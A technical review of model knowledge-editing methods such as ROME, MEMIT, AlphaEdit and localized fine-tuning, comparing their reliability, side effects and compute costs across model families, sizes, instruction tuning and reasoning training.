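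A stricter check, apparently also on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared the exact wording of answers to zsRE locality questions before and after editing. Only 1.3 per cent stayed identical after the full series of AlphaEdit edits, compared with 67.2 per cent for WISE and 100 per cent for GRACE. Many of the changed answers may have meant the same as before, but the proof that AlphaEdit leaves outputs for preserved knowledge unchanged doesn't cover most of the knowledge these questions test.

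AlphaEdit's own evaluation used LLaMA3, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, according to NUS Computing. It included no Mistral or Qwen models, so the later failures on those models don't contradict the original results. They show that AlphaEdit's success on LLaMA3, the only one of the three with a gated MLP, did not carry over to other models with gated MLPs.

### Architecture or untuned settings?

Ren and colleagues investigated why AlphaEdit failed on Llama-2 and Mistral. They first used EasyEdit, then the original AlphaEdit code, and got the same failures with both, so a fault in EasyEdit alone can't explain them. With the original code, they fixed the threshold at 0.02 and tried two values of β. The table shows reliability after one edit and after the whole dataset.

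| Model | β | zsRE, one edit | zsRE, all edits | WikiData_counterfact, one edit | WikiData_counterfact, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 51.2 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 86.6 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
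| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10 | 47.5 | near 0 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings and fundamentally incompatible or unstable with Llama-2 and Mistral. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. Even on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability on WikiData_counterfact fell to zero with β = 1.

The single-edit results suggest that β was still too low for Mistral. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising β from 1 to 10 lowered single-edit reliability, as the formula predicts, because each edit moved the output less far toward its target. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same increase doubled single-edit reliability on both datasets. A weaker edit can work better only if the stronger one was damaging the model's answer. Ren and colleagues tested no value above 10, so the next step would be to try 100 or 1,000.

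Mistral's performance also starts to drop at the first edit. With β = 1, a single zsRE edit cut Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the locality questions from 13.3 to 1.2 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 14.3 to 11.0 per cent. Damage that accumulates over thousands of edits can't explain this difference.

Unlike MEMIT's λ, two of AlphaEdit's constants have effects that depend on the size of a model's keys, because AlphaEdit compares the eigenvalues of C with a fixed threshold and adds β to squared key lengths. If the threshold is 0.02 and ordinary keys have an average squared length of 0.05 along some direction, AlphaEdit protects that direction. In a model whose keys are half as long, the average is 0.0125, and AlphaEdit treats the same direction as free to change. If a model's keys are small enough, every direction falls below the threshold and the projection protects nothing.

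Differences in key size could therefore explain much of AlphaEdit's failure on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither study reports how many directions fell below the threshold on each model, so this remains a hypothesis. A researcher could check the hypothesis in minutes once C is available.

Architecture alone is a weak explanation for why AlphaEdit works better on some models than others. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, gated MLPs, and token vectors and keys of the same size, yet AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE was 64.5 per cent on one and 3.3 per cent on the other. Even within one family, Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit kept 28.1 per cent of its zsRE edits on Llama-2-13B but none on Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the two models share the same basic design.

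Training could still make one family more fragile than another, and the best evidence concerns Mistral. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RLEdit all removed most of Mistral-7B's capability on zsRE, and in an earlier study PMET destroyed another Mistral-7B model within 20 edits. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of each model on the 3,000 zsRE facts. Fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B's capability intact at 59.1 but reduced LLaMA3-8B's to 40.4 and Mistral-7B's to 16.1. It uses no covariance matrix or threshold, so neither can explain these drops, but a learning rate that was too high for Mistral-7B could explain its result. Mistral-7B was also the only one of the three without instruction tuning, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the family.

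UltraEdit's results suggest that Mistral can absorb thousands of weight changes. On zsRE, Mistral-7B kept 44.2 of its 44.8 capability points, and UltraEdit was more reliable on it than on the other two models. Qwen2.5-7B looks even less fragile, since it kept most or all of its capability under MEMIT, RLEdit and UltraEdit. Its collapse under AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect models better than MEMIT does, suggests a problem with AlphaEdit's constants or code on Qwen.

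Yang and colleagues did not design their comparison to separate these causes. Apart from the batch size, they kept each baseline at the configuration in its official implementation. For their own method, LocFT-BF, a form of fine-tuning that won the comparison, they tested every layer and several parts of each layer on all three models, including 160 locations for LLaMA3-8B alone. They selected the locations using 1,000 facts from zsRE, which is also one of the three test datasets. The baseline scores therefore show what a user would get from the published settings, but the methods may be capable of much better results.

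A fairer test would give every method the same tuning budget on each model, with separate facts for tuning and testing. For AlphaEdit, that means trying different layers, values of β over several orders of magnitude, and thresholds that leave the same share of ordinary key length unprotected on every model. If Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B then kept most of their edits, the earlier settings caused the collapse. If they still collapsed even though single edits succeeded and the projection worked as intended, the cause would have to be in the models. Repeating the test on base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the family rather than from instruction tuning.

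### MeG: a new neuron for each question

Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, tested their method, MeG, on three families: Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. MeG adds a single neuron to one MLP and generates new weights for that neuron for each question.

The researchers first optimise a separate neuron for each fact while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a usable output step by step, to produce the right neuron from an encoding of the question. A text encoder trained on pairs of paraphrases helps reworded questions lead to similar neurons. Adding more facts doesn't change the original model any further, so edits can't accumulate in its weights.

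MeG uses a second network to detect whether a question concerns an edited fact. The researchers give each edited question one of ten random labels and train the network to predict the label. The network's predictions become confident for the training questions but remain uncertain for others. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, MeG sets the new neuron's weights to zero, so the original model answers without the edit.

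Wan and colleagues edited 1,024 to 10,000 facts at once from zsRE and CounterFact, and report that MeG outperformed MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN, a hypernetwork method for large batches, on all three models. Their combined score averages reliability, generalization and locality, each measured with and without teacher forcing. MeG's largest advantage was in locality, because its design leaves the original answer to an unrelated question unchanged when the question is routed correctly. Questions about other facts about an edited subject would be a harder test of the router, since they are more similar to the edited questions.

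These results are better evidence of breadth than a test on Llama-3 alone, but they share the usual bias toward the new method, because Wan and colleagues searched for the best layer for MeG's neuron on each model but adapted the baselines from official code. They did not test Mistral or Qwen, the families on which AlphaEdit fails, and they wrote all the facts in one batch. Unlike weight edits, MeG also needs 50 steps of its diffusion model before the language model can answer each question about an edited fact.

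### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open models replace some or all of their MLPs with mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This complicates locate-then-edit methods, which need one matrix and one key for each fact, because the subject's last token may go to several experts, each with its own down-projecting matrix and keys. If earlier text changes the token's vector, the router may also send the token to different experts, and an edit to the original ones would then have no effect.

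Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token, so editing that expert is a way around the routing problem. Yang and colleagues tried this on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has about 2.7 billion parameters active for each token. They used LocFT-BF to fine-tune only the shared expert's down-projection matrix in layer 20 on 1,000 facts from QAEdit. Reliability was 96.3 per cent, generalization was 40.7, and capability fell slightly, from 47.1 to 45.6.

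The experiment shows that a shared expert can store many new facts without much damage to the rest of the model. It tested fine-tuning, though, so it gives little evidence about whether MEMIT's or AlphaEdit's formulas would work on the same matrix. Mixture-of-experts models without a shared expert, such as Mistral AI's Mixtral, would need a different approach, because no single MLP in a layer processes every token.

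## Do larger models take edits better?

The evidence doesn't show that larger models take edits better, and there is very little of it for models above 14 billion parameters. ROME works as well on one 20B model as on GPT-J, and it may damage larger models more slowly. But a long series of ROME or MEND edits still ruins 13B and 14B models, and MEMIT has sometimes done worse on a larger model than on a smaller one.

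The table lists the larger models in the studies that allow some comparison by size.

| Model | Parameters | Methods tested | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 12 billion | ROME, MEMIT | Li and colleagues |
| OPT-13B | 13 billion | ROME, MEMIT | Yao and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | ROME, MEMIT, MEND, AlphaEdit | Ren and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | ROME, MEND | Ren and colleagues |
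| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | RLEdit, UltraEdit, localized fine-tuning | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | ROME, MEMIT | Yao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | 32 and 72 billion | localized fine-tuning | Yang and colleagues |

None of these studies ran ROME, MEMIT, MEND or AlphaEdit on a model above 20 billion parameters. EasyEdit's developers claim that the software supports models of up to 65 billion, but this is not a measured editing result. Most comparisons by size also include other differences, because the larger model often comes from another family and rarely has editing settings tuned as well as a 7B model's.

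### GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-13B

In 2023, Yao and colleagues made single edits on GPT-NeoX-20B and on Meta's OPT-13B, using the same datasets as for GPT-J.

| Method and dataset | Score | GPT-J (6B) | OPT-13B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | reliability | 99.2 | 22.2 | 99.3 |
| ROME, zsRE | generalization | 94.9 | 6.1 | 95.5 |
| ROME, CounterFact | reliability | 99.8 | 36.9 | 99.8 |
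| ROME, CounterFact | generalization | 86.6 | 2.9 | 85.5 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | reliability | 99.2 | 8.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | generalization | 87.2 | 2.9 | 71.4 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | reliability | 99.9 | 5.0 | 87.2 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | generalization | 73.1 | 0.4 | 70.3 |

ROME did almost exactly as well on GPT-NeoX-20B as on GPT-J, but MEMIT's reliability was 22 points lower on zsRE and 13 points lower on CounterFact on the larger model. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to MEMIT's reliance on calculations over several layers, but unsuitable settings could have the same effect. MEMIT's inventors saw only a slight drop from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX, but they used the more lenient probability comparison, so the two sets of results don't show how much better settings would have helped.

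Portability hardly changed with size. After ROME edits, GPT-NeoX-20B correctly answered 51.0 per cent of the questions that need one more step of reasoning, and GPT-J answered 50.9 per cent. With MEMIT, the score fell from 52.7 per cent on GPT-J to 49.6 on GPT-NeoX-20B. The larger model did somewhat better when the question used an alias for the subject, scoring 44.6 per cent against 37.4 with ROME and 31.0 against 27.7 with MEMIT.

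ROME and MEMIT fail on OPT-13B because both need to invert a matrix built from the key covariance matrix C, and Yao and colleagues found that OPT-13B's matrix has no inverse. They also tried an approximate solution by least squares, but the results were unsatisfactory.

OPT's activation function, ReLU, probably explains why C has no inverse. ReLU turns every negative number into exactly zero. If some entry of the key is zero for every token in the Wikipedia sample, the matching row and column of C contain only zeros, so C can't be inverted. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the gated MLPs of Llama, Mistral and Qwen use smoother functions that seldom return an exact zero. If this explanation is right, smaller OPT models could fail in the same way and a 70B Llama model need not, so OPT-13B's failure is poor evidence about the effect of size.

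### Does the damage slow down as models grow?

The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison by size because EleutherAI trained them all on the same data in the same order. Li and colleagues edited six of them with ROME and MEMIT and tracked their scores on four benchmarks as the edits accumulated. Scores fell more slowly on the larger models with ROME, but the rate of decline didn't seem to depend on size with MEMIT. They say the MEMIT result also holds for PMET, although they list only ROME and MEMIT as the methods in this experiment.

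Li and colleagues list as a general finding that larger models show fewer side effects after editing, and their abstract repeats this without limiting it to ROME. But they also report that it doesn't hold for MEMIT.

Even the ROME result could mean either that a larger model absorbs the same edit with less harm or that the settings for the larger models produced weaker edits. Li and colleagues chose not to measure edit success, so their scores can't show which is right. Pythia models are also weak by current standards. Even the 12B model scores close to chance on MMLU, so a gradual decline would be hard to see.

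In theory, edits should do somewhat less damage in larger models, because their keys have more entries and random vectors overlap less as they get longer. Keys have 3,072 entries in Pythia-160M and 20,480 in Pythia-12B. The typical cosine between two random vectors with n entries is about 1/√n, or 0.018 for the small model and 0.007 for the large one. If keys were random, an edit to one fact would affect an unrelated fact about 2.6 times less strongly in the 12B model. But real keys are far from random. The same argument applies to MEMIT, whose damage didn't shrink with size, so key overlap can't be the only factor.

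Ren and colleagues tested larger models with gated MLPs. The table shows reliability on zsRE when the edited model generates its own answer, after one edit and after the full set of about 1,300 edits. The single-edit scores for the 8B model come from only 100 facts.

| Method | Edits | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | one | 80 | 57.4 | 68.5 |
| ROME | all | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
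| MEMIT | one | 79 | 32.6 | – |
| MEMIT | all | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| AlphaEdit | one | 83 | 37.7 | – |
| AlphaEdit | all | 69.5 | 28.1 | – |
| MEND | one | 18 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| MEND | all | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The smallest model has the best single-edit scores in every row, but the three models come from different generations and families, so this doesn't mean that size makes editing harder. A few billion extra parameters were not enough to make up for other differences between the models. Qwen3-14B has no results for MEMIT or AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit failed on Qwen2.5-7B, and results from a second Qwen model would have helped to explain why.

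ROME, MEMIT and MEND ended at or near zero on both Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B. AlphaEdit and WISE did better on the 13B model, with WISE rising from 8.2 to 15.1 per cent. However, the 7B model was the chat version, and Ren and colleagues list the 13B model without that label, so a difference in post-training may account for some of the gain.

MEND's low single-edit scores at 13B and 14B are more likely to come from badly trained hypernetworks than from a limit set by model size, because the edits changed almost nothing. Llama-2-13B gave the requested answer to 3.0 per cent of the edited questions before any editing and 1.8 per cent after a MEND edit. For Qwen3-14B the figures were 2.2 and 1.7 per cent. Answers to the locality questions also barely changed.

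The larger models were no better at preserving other facts after a single edit. One ROME edit reduced the share of locality questions answered correctly from 12.6 to 5.6 per cent on Llama-2-13B and from 11.7 to 6.0 per cent on Qwen3-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share also fell by about half, from 14 to 7 per cent, though the 7 per cent figure again comes from only 100 edits.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much ROME disturbs the ten strongest directions at layer 30 of Llama-2-13B. After 20 edits, agreement with the original directions was 0.62, compared with 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but after 100 edits it was below 0.01 on both. The larger model may be damaged more slowly, but the measurements are erratic. Agreement on Llama-2-13B was 0.008 after eight edits, 0.004 after nine and 0.99 after ten, a rise that steadily accumulating damage can't explain. The two models were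 also measured at different relative depths, since layer 30 is the second-to-last layer of the 8B model but only about three-quarters of the way up the 13B model.

### RLEdit and UltraEdit at 14B

Yang and colleagues report that the two strongest rivals to their own method performed worse on Qwen2.5-14B than on Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,000 zsRE edits on each model. When choosing layers for the 14B model, they tried both the same layer numbers as in the 7B model and the same relative depth.

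| Method | Score | 7B | 14B, same layer numbers | 14B, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | reliability | 37.3 | 8.9 | 30.5 |
| RLEdit | generalization | 24.9 | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| UltraEdit | reliability | 44.1 | 12.5 | 34.2 |
| UltraEdit | generalization | 19.0 | 8.1 | 22.3 |
| Localized fine-tuning | reliability | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Localized fine-tuning | generalization | 83.4 | 78.8 | 77.9 |

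Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5-14B has 48, so the seventh layer is a quarter of the way up the smaller model but only about 15 per cent of the way up the larger one. The equivalent layer in the larger model is the twelfth. Moving the edits to the same relative depth recovered about three-quarters of the reliability RLEdit had lost and more than two-thirds of what UltraEdit had lost. UltraEdit's generalization ended slightly above its 7B score.

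The results suggest that layer numbers from a 7B model don't transfer to a deeper one. They give weaker support to Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion that both methods have severely limited scalability. With the depth corrected, RLEdit still loses 7 points and UltraEdit 10, though searching for the best layers at 14B might reduce those losses.

RLEdit's scores also vary considerably at a fixed model size. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 54.6 per cent after 3,000 zsRE edits in the same paper's main comparison, but only 37.3 per cent here after 1,000, which should be easier. That 17-point gap is more than twice the remaining loss between 7B and 14B.

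Neither method damaged the 14B model, whose capability score was 62.6 before editing and between 60.5 and 63.1 afterwards. The edits did not work, which is a different problem from the collapse that ROME and MEMIT cause.

### The 72B result

The largest models in any of these studies are Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which Yang and colleagues edited with localized fine-tuning. This method trains one part of one layer on all the edits together, in repeated passes. Searching every layer of a 72B model for the best location would have taken too much compute, so they chose the location with the same two rules they used at 14B. For the 72B model, which has 80 layers, one rule gives layer 6 and the other gives layer 19.

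With 1,000 zsRE edits, reliability was at least 98.6 per cent at every size from 7B to 72B. Generalization fell as the models grew, from 83.4 per cent at 7B to 78–79 per cent at 14B and 65–70 per cent at 32B and 72B. The two largest models scored between 60.3 and 64.7 on capability after editing, compared with 63.7 and 64.8 before.

The method scales on reliability and capability, as Yang and colleagues claim, but the edits carried over to paraphrases less well in the larger models. The choice of layer may be partly responsible, because the researchers searched thoroughly for the best layer only in the 7B model, using zsRE facts, and transferred the result to the others. The number of training passes and the learning rate could also matter. Larger models may also memorise the exact wording of a question more easily without connecting it to other wordings. The experiment can't distinguish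 between these explanations.

They then made 100,000 zsRE edits on Qwen2.5-72B. Reliability was 99.8 per cent, generalization was 57.6, and capability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. To their knowledge, no earlier method had made that many edits, or edited a model that large, without loss of general ability.

A 72B model can evidently take in 100,000 new answers through edits to a single layer and still do well on ordinary benchmarks. But more than 40 per cent of the edits didn't carry over to a reworded question. The five benchmarks also don't measure what happened to other facts about the edited subjects, and those are the facts that single edits damage most on 7B and 8B models.

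It's not clear that the 72B model's size helped, because the same method also kept near-perfect reliability and general ability after 100,000 edits on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. No other method was tested on the 72B model, so the result provides no direct evidence about ROME, MEMIT, MEND or AlphaEdit at that scale.

### Does the covariance matrix rule out large models?

Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of tests on larger models to the large covariance and projection matrices that ROME and AlphaEdit need. They argue that these matrices take too much memory and time to be practical for larger models. This claim can be checked with simple arithmetic.

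C has one row and one column for each entry of the key. In 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so the size of C in bytes is four times the square of the key length.

| Model | Key length | Size of C for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 1.07 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 0.82 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,672 | 3.29 GB |

Llama-3-70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, but its matrix C is only four times as large. ROME needs one such matrix. MEMIT would need about 16 GB for five layers, and AlphaEdit about 33 GB, because it keeps both a projection matrix and a running record of earlier keys for each layer. The model's weights take 140 GB even in 16-bit precision, so anyone who can load the model can also store the matrices, and the program can load them one layer at a time.

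Inverting the matrix is also manageable. Doubling the key length multiplies the work by about eight, but inverting a matrix of this size still takes seconds or minutes on a modern graphics card.

Collecting the keys takes much longer. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT's standard procedure runs the model on about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. (ROME's inventors describe a sample of about 100,000, which would match this total if each item were a passage of about 440 tokens.) On one 48 GB A6000 card, this took about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B. MEMIT usually edits six layers of GPT-J and five of Llama-2-7B, so collecting the keys takes about 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 for Llama-2-7B.

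LOKI, another editing method, takes about 25 hours on a newer H200 card to gather statistics for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. That is about 47 minutes per layer, and ROME needs statistics for only one layer.

These computations are needed only once, since C can be reused for every later edit to the same original model. Gupta and colleagues say the time grows in proportion to model size. On that basis, one layer of a 70B model would take about 80 hours at the A6000's speed, although the model would not fit on that card. This is expensive for a university group but feasible.

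Most of the 44 million tokens also seem unnecessary. C is invertible only if the sample contains enough independent keys. For a single MEMIT edit, the minimum is one fewer than the key length, because the edit supplies one more key, so GPT-J needs 16,383. Gupta and colleagues compared small multiples of this minimum with the full sample, using CounterFact edits in batches of 1 to 1,024.

The minimum number of tokens gave poor results, but about twice as many were enough for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, that is about 32,000 tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the original number. Llama-2-7B needed more. With small samples and batches of fewer than ten edits, MEMIT's matrix sometimes could not be inverted. Gupta and colleagues attributed this to strongly correlated keys and fixed it by adding a small regularization term. With ten times the minimum, about 0.25 per cent of the original number,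 MEMIT and EMMET came reliably close to their normal scores on Llama-2-7B. The researchers recommend this multiple for general use.

For Llama-3-70B, ten times the key length is about 287,000 tokens. If the time falls in proportion to the number of tokens, one layer would take about half an hour instead of 80 hours.

This saving is less certain than it looks, because the researchers didn't test it on models larger than Llama-2-7B and left sequential editing and general ability to future work. A poor estimate of C could do more harm elsewhere without lowering edit success, and that harm could build up over a series of edits. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would detect only some of it. Someone editing a 70B model for practical use would do better to start with a larger sample and reduce it only after checking benchmark scores.

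### What else makes large models expensive to edit

Memory for the model is a bigger practical obstacle than memory for C. With EasyEdit's settings, ROME needs 31 GB for Llama-2-7B. At the same ratio, a 70B model would need over 300 GB, or at least four 80 GB cards, and the code would have to divide the model among them. Yang and colleagues say that technical constraints prevent most editing methods from running in parallel across cards, so they tested only RLEdit and UltraEdit at 14B. This limitation comes more from existing code than from the formulas. Using 16-bit weights would roughly halve the memory needed.

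MEND's hypernetwork would also take a lot of resources to train. If the seven hours and 60 GB needed for GPT-J grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70B model would need more than 80 hours and 700 GB.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit take longer with each added edit because they search for a value vector for every fact, which requires many forward and backward passes through the model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA3-8B, zsRE edits took an average of 9.9 seconds each with MEMIT, 12.3 with AlphaEdit and 0.27 with localized fine-tuning. The table gives estimated times for a 70B model, scaled from these by the number of parameters and assuming hardware of the same speed.

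| Method | One edit | 1,000 edits | 100,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87 seconds | 24 hours | 100 days |
| AlphaEdit | 108 seconds | 30 hours | 125 days |
| Localized fine-tuning | 2.4 seconds | 40 minutes | under 3 days |

These estimates are rough, and extra hardware would shorten the computing time, because MEMIT searches for each value in a batch separately and several copies of the model could share the work. But the estimates suggest that Yang and colleagues are right about very large numbers of edits and wrong about small ones. A test of ROME or MEMIT with 1,000 edits on a 70B model would take days of computing, which a well-equipped laboratory could run.

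## What do instruction tuning and reasoning training change?

Instruction tuning doesn't consistently make a model easier or harder to edit. In paired tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the tuned version's benchmark scores sometimes fell later than the untuned version's and sometimes sooner. Reasoning training seems to matter more. On the one reasoning model with detailed results, single ROME and AlphaEdit edits succeeded about half as often as on an ordinary chat model built from the same base.

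GPT-J is a base model, trained only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains a base model further to answer requests, which produces a chat or "instruct" model. Most of the reruns on newer models use an instruct model. A reasoning model has had additional training to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### What a chat model changes for an editor

A chat model receives its prompt inside a template, a fixed layout of special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply starts. Many templates also put a general instruction, called a system message, before the user's text.

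Like any text before the subject's name, the template changes the key. ROME's random prefixes give some protection, but they are ordinary text, not template markers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit was for the key (1, 1), and the row vector (0.2, 0.8) set how much of the shift each input received. If the template moves the key to (1, 0.5), the matrix applies only 0.2 + 0.4 = 60 per cent of the intended shift. Computing the edit with the template in place avoids this, but the edit may then be weaker on prompts without the template.

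The template also puts markers between the question and the answer. ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes the new object probable immediately after the edit prompt, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". A chat model may start its reply with a sentence about the university and name the city ten tokens later, at a position the value search never tested. A longer reply also gives the model more chances to contradict the edit, as often happened in the QAEdit study when answers ran to a natural stop.

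Edits to chat models are harder to score because these models learn to decline some requests and to correct false claims, and every CounterFact edit is a false claim. A reply such as "Gazi University is not in Glasgow" contains the target, "Glasgow", so a text search would count it as a success. A reply that declines to answer would count as a failed edit, even if the model would give the new fact when asked differently. The original LLaMA-7B, a base model, also often declined to answer in the RippleEdits tests.

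### Base and tuned versions of the same model

These differences could make edits look better or worse, so measuring the effect requires comparing the base and tuned versions of the same model. Li and colleagues did this with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, applying the same sequence of CounterFact edits to both versions of each. The table shows the models' MMLU and GSM8K scores.

| Model | Method and edits | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned |
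|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | none | 45.9 | 45.2 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama2-7B | MEMIT, 50 | 45.7 | 46.8 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B | MEMIT, 100 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 62.3 | 53.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME, 50 | 38.6 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME, 100 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT, 50 | 62.1 | 53.3 | 39.7 | 34.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT, 100 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
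| Mistral-7B | PMET, 20 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-7B | PMET, 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best evidence that instruction tuning helps comes from MEMIT on Llama2-7B. After 100 edits, the base model had lost almost a third of its GSM8K score and the chat model about a tenth. On CommonsenseQA, the base model lost 5.5 points and the chat model 0.9. However, the chat results stop at 100 edits. The base model collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 edits, and the chat model could have collapsed in the same range.

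The chat model's starting scores are also doubtful. A single MEMIT edit apparently raised its MMLU score from 45.2 to 47.2, and the scores after MEND edits are all about 47.3. One edit to one fact should not add two points, so Li and colleagues may have measured the unedited model differently. If the score after one edit is taken as the starting point, the chat model lost slightly more on MMLU over the series than the base model (2.3 points against 1.6), though it still lost less on the other three benchmarks.

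The table omits ROME and PMET on Llama2-7B because the "chat" results for those methods are nearly identical to the base model's. After one ROME edit, the base and chat models both score 15.3 on GSM8K, although the unedited chat model scored 20.3. After 50 edits, their MMLU scores are 27.01 and 27.00. Li and colleagues probably edited the base model both times, in which case the "chat" results don't show how instruction tuning affects editing.

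On Mistral-7B, the effect of tuning depends on the editing method. The tuned version kept more of its scores under ROME and lasted longer under PMET. But 100 MEMIT edits reduced its scores to zero on all four benchmarks, while the base version still scored 31.8 on CommonsenseQA. Ten edits with KN, an older method that changes individual neurons, also destroyed the tuned version's performance but left the base version's MMLU score almost intact.

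Li and colleagues state in their abstract that instruction-tuned models are more robust to editing. Elsewhere they say that most methods affect the tuned and untuned versions comparably, which fits their results better. They used only one order of edits, so a difference between 50 and 100 edits could come from a single damaging edit like those seen on GPT-J. As with the Pythia models, weaker edits could also explain why a tuned model kept its scores. Repeating the comparison with several random orders and also scoring the edits would resolve most of this uncertainty.

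### Do edits make a chat model less safe?

Li and colleagues conclude that a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety, even if the model was trained to be safe. The table shows the scores they report for the two tuned models on TruthfulQA and the hate-speech test ToxiGen.

| Method and edits | TruthfulQA, Llama2-chat | ToxiGen, Llama2-chat | TruthfulQA, Mistral-Instruct | ToxiGen, Mistral-Instruct |
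|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| ROME, 20 | 29.1 | 48.7 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| ROME, 50 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| ROME, 100 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 28.3 | 52.5 |
| MEMIT, 20 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 39.2 | 49.1 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 38.1 | 47.7 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 23.5 | 58.4 |

TruthfulQA scores change little after 20 edits. ROME lowers Llama2-chat's score from 30.2 to 29.1, a difference of nine of the benchmark's 817 questions. The loss after 50 ROME edits is substantial, at nearly 13 points on Mistral-Instruct, but that model also lost 12 points on MMLU. The edits had damaged the model generally, so the TruthfulQA drop doesn't show that safety training is especially fragile. After 50 MEMIT edits, MMLU had barely changed and TruthfulQA was only one or two points lower.

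ToxiGen is even less informative, because the unedited models had almost no measured ability on it for editing to damage. Models that had completely collapsed repeatedly scored either 43.3 or 56.7, which add up to 100, as we would expect if a broken model gives every statement the same label. The unedited base models scored 42.8 and 42.5, no better than a broken model. The unedited tuned models did worse than a program that always picks the more common label, which would score 56.7.

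The safety scores also probably contain a copying error. Up to 100 edits, PMET's scores on the two base models are almost identical to ROME's, even though 100 edits destroyed Llama2-7B's MMLU score with ROME and left it unchanged with PMET.

Neither benchmark measures whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests, although Li and colleagues describe the experiment as a study of malicious prompts. A direct test would give the edited and unedited models the same harmful requests and count how many each fulfils. It would also need harmless requests, to distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that returns empty strings to everything.

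### Single edits on a reasoning model

Ren and colleagues tested both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text from its larger R1 model. The two models come from the same base and differ only in post-training, so comparing them shows the effect of post-training much better than comparing models from different families.

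The table shows scores on zsRE after single edits. Each figure for the Instruct model is an average over 100 facts. The same seems to be true of the reasoning model, judging by the whole-number scores.

| Method | Reliability, Instruct | Reliability, reasoning | Generalization, Instruct | Generalization, reasoning | Portability, Instruct | Portability, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 36 | 71 | 42 | 9 | 18 |
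| AlphaEdit | 83 | 43 | 51 | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| MEND | 18 | 36 | 26 | 42 | 12 | 15 |

ROME and AlphaEdit lose at least 40 points of reliability on the reasoning model, far more than chance could explain with 100 facts. MEND improves, but its reliability and generalization on the reasoning model are identical to ROME's, which may be a coincidence or another copying error. ROME's portability doubles, perhaps because written reasoning helps the model work out consequences of the new fact. The sample is too small to be sure, and AlphaEdit shows no such gain.

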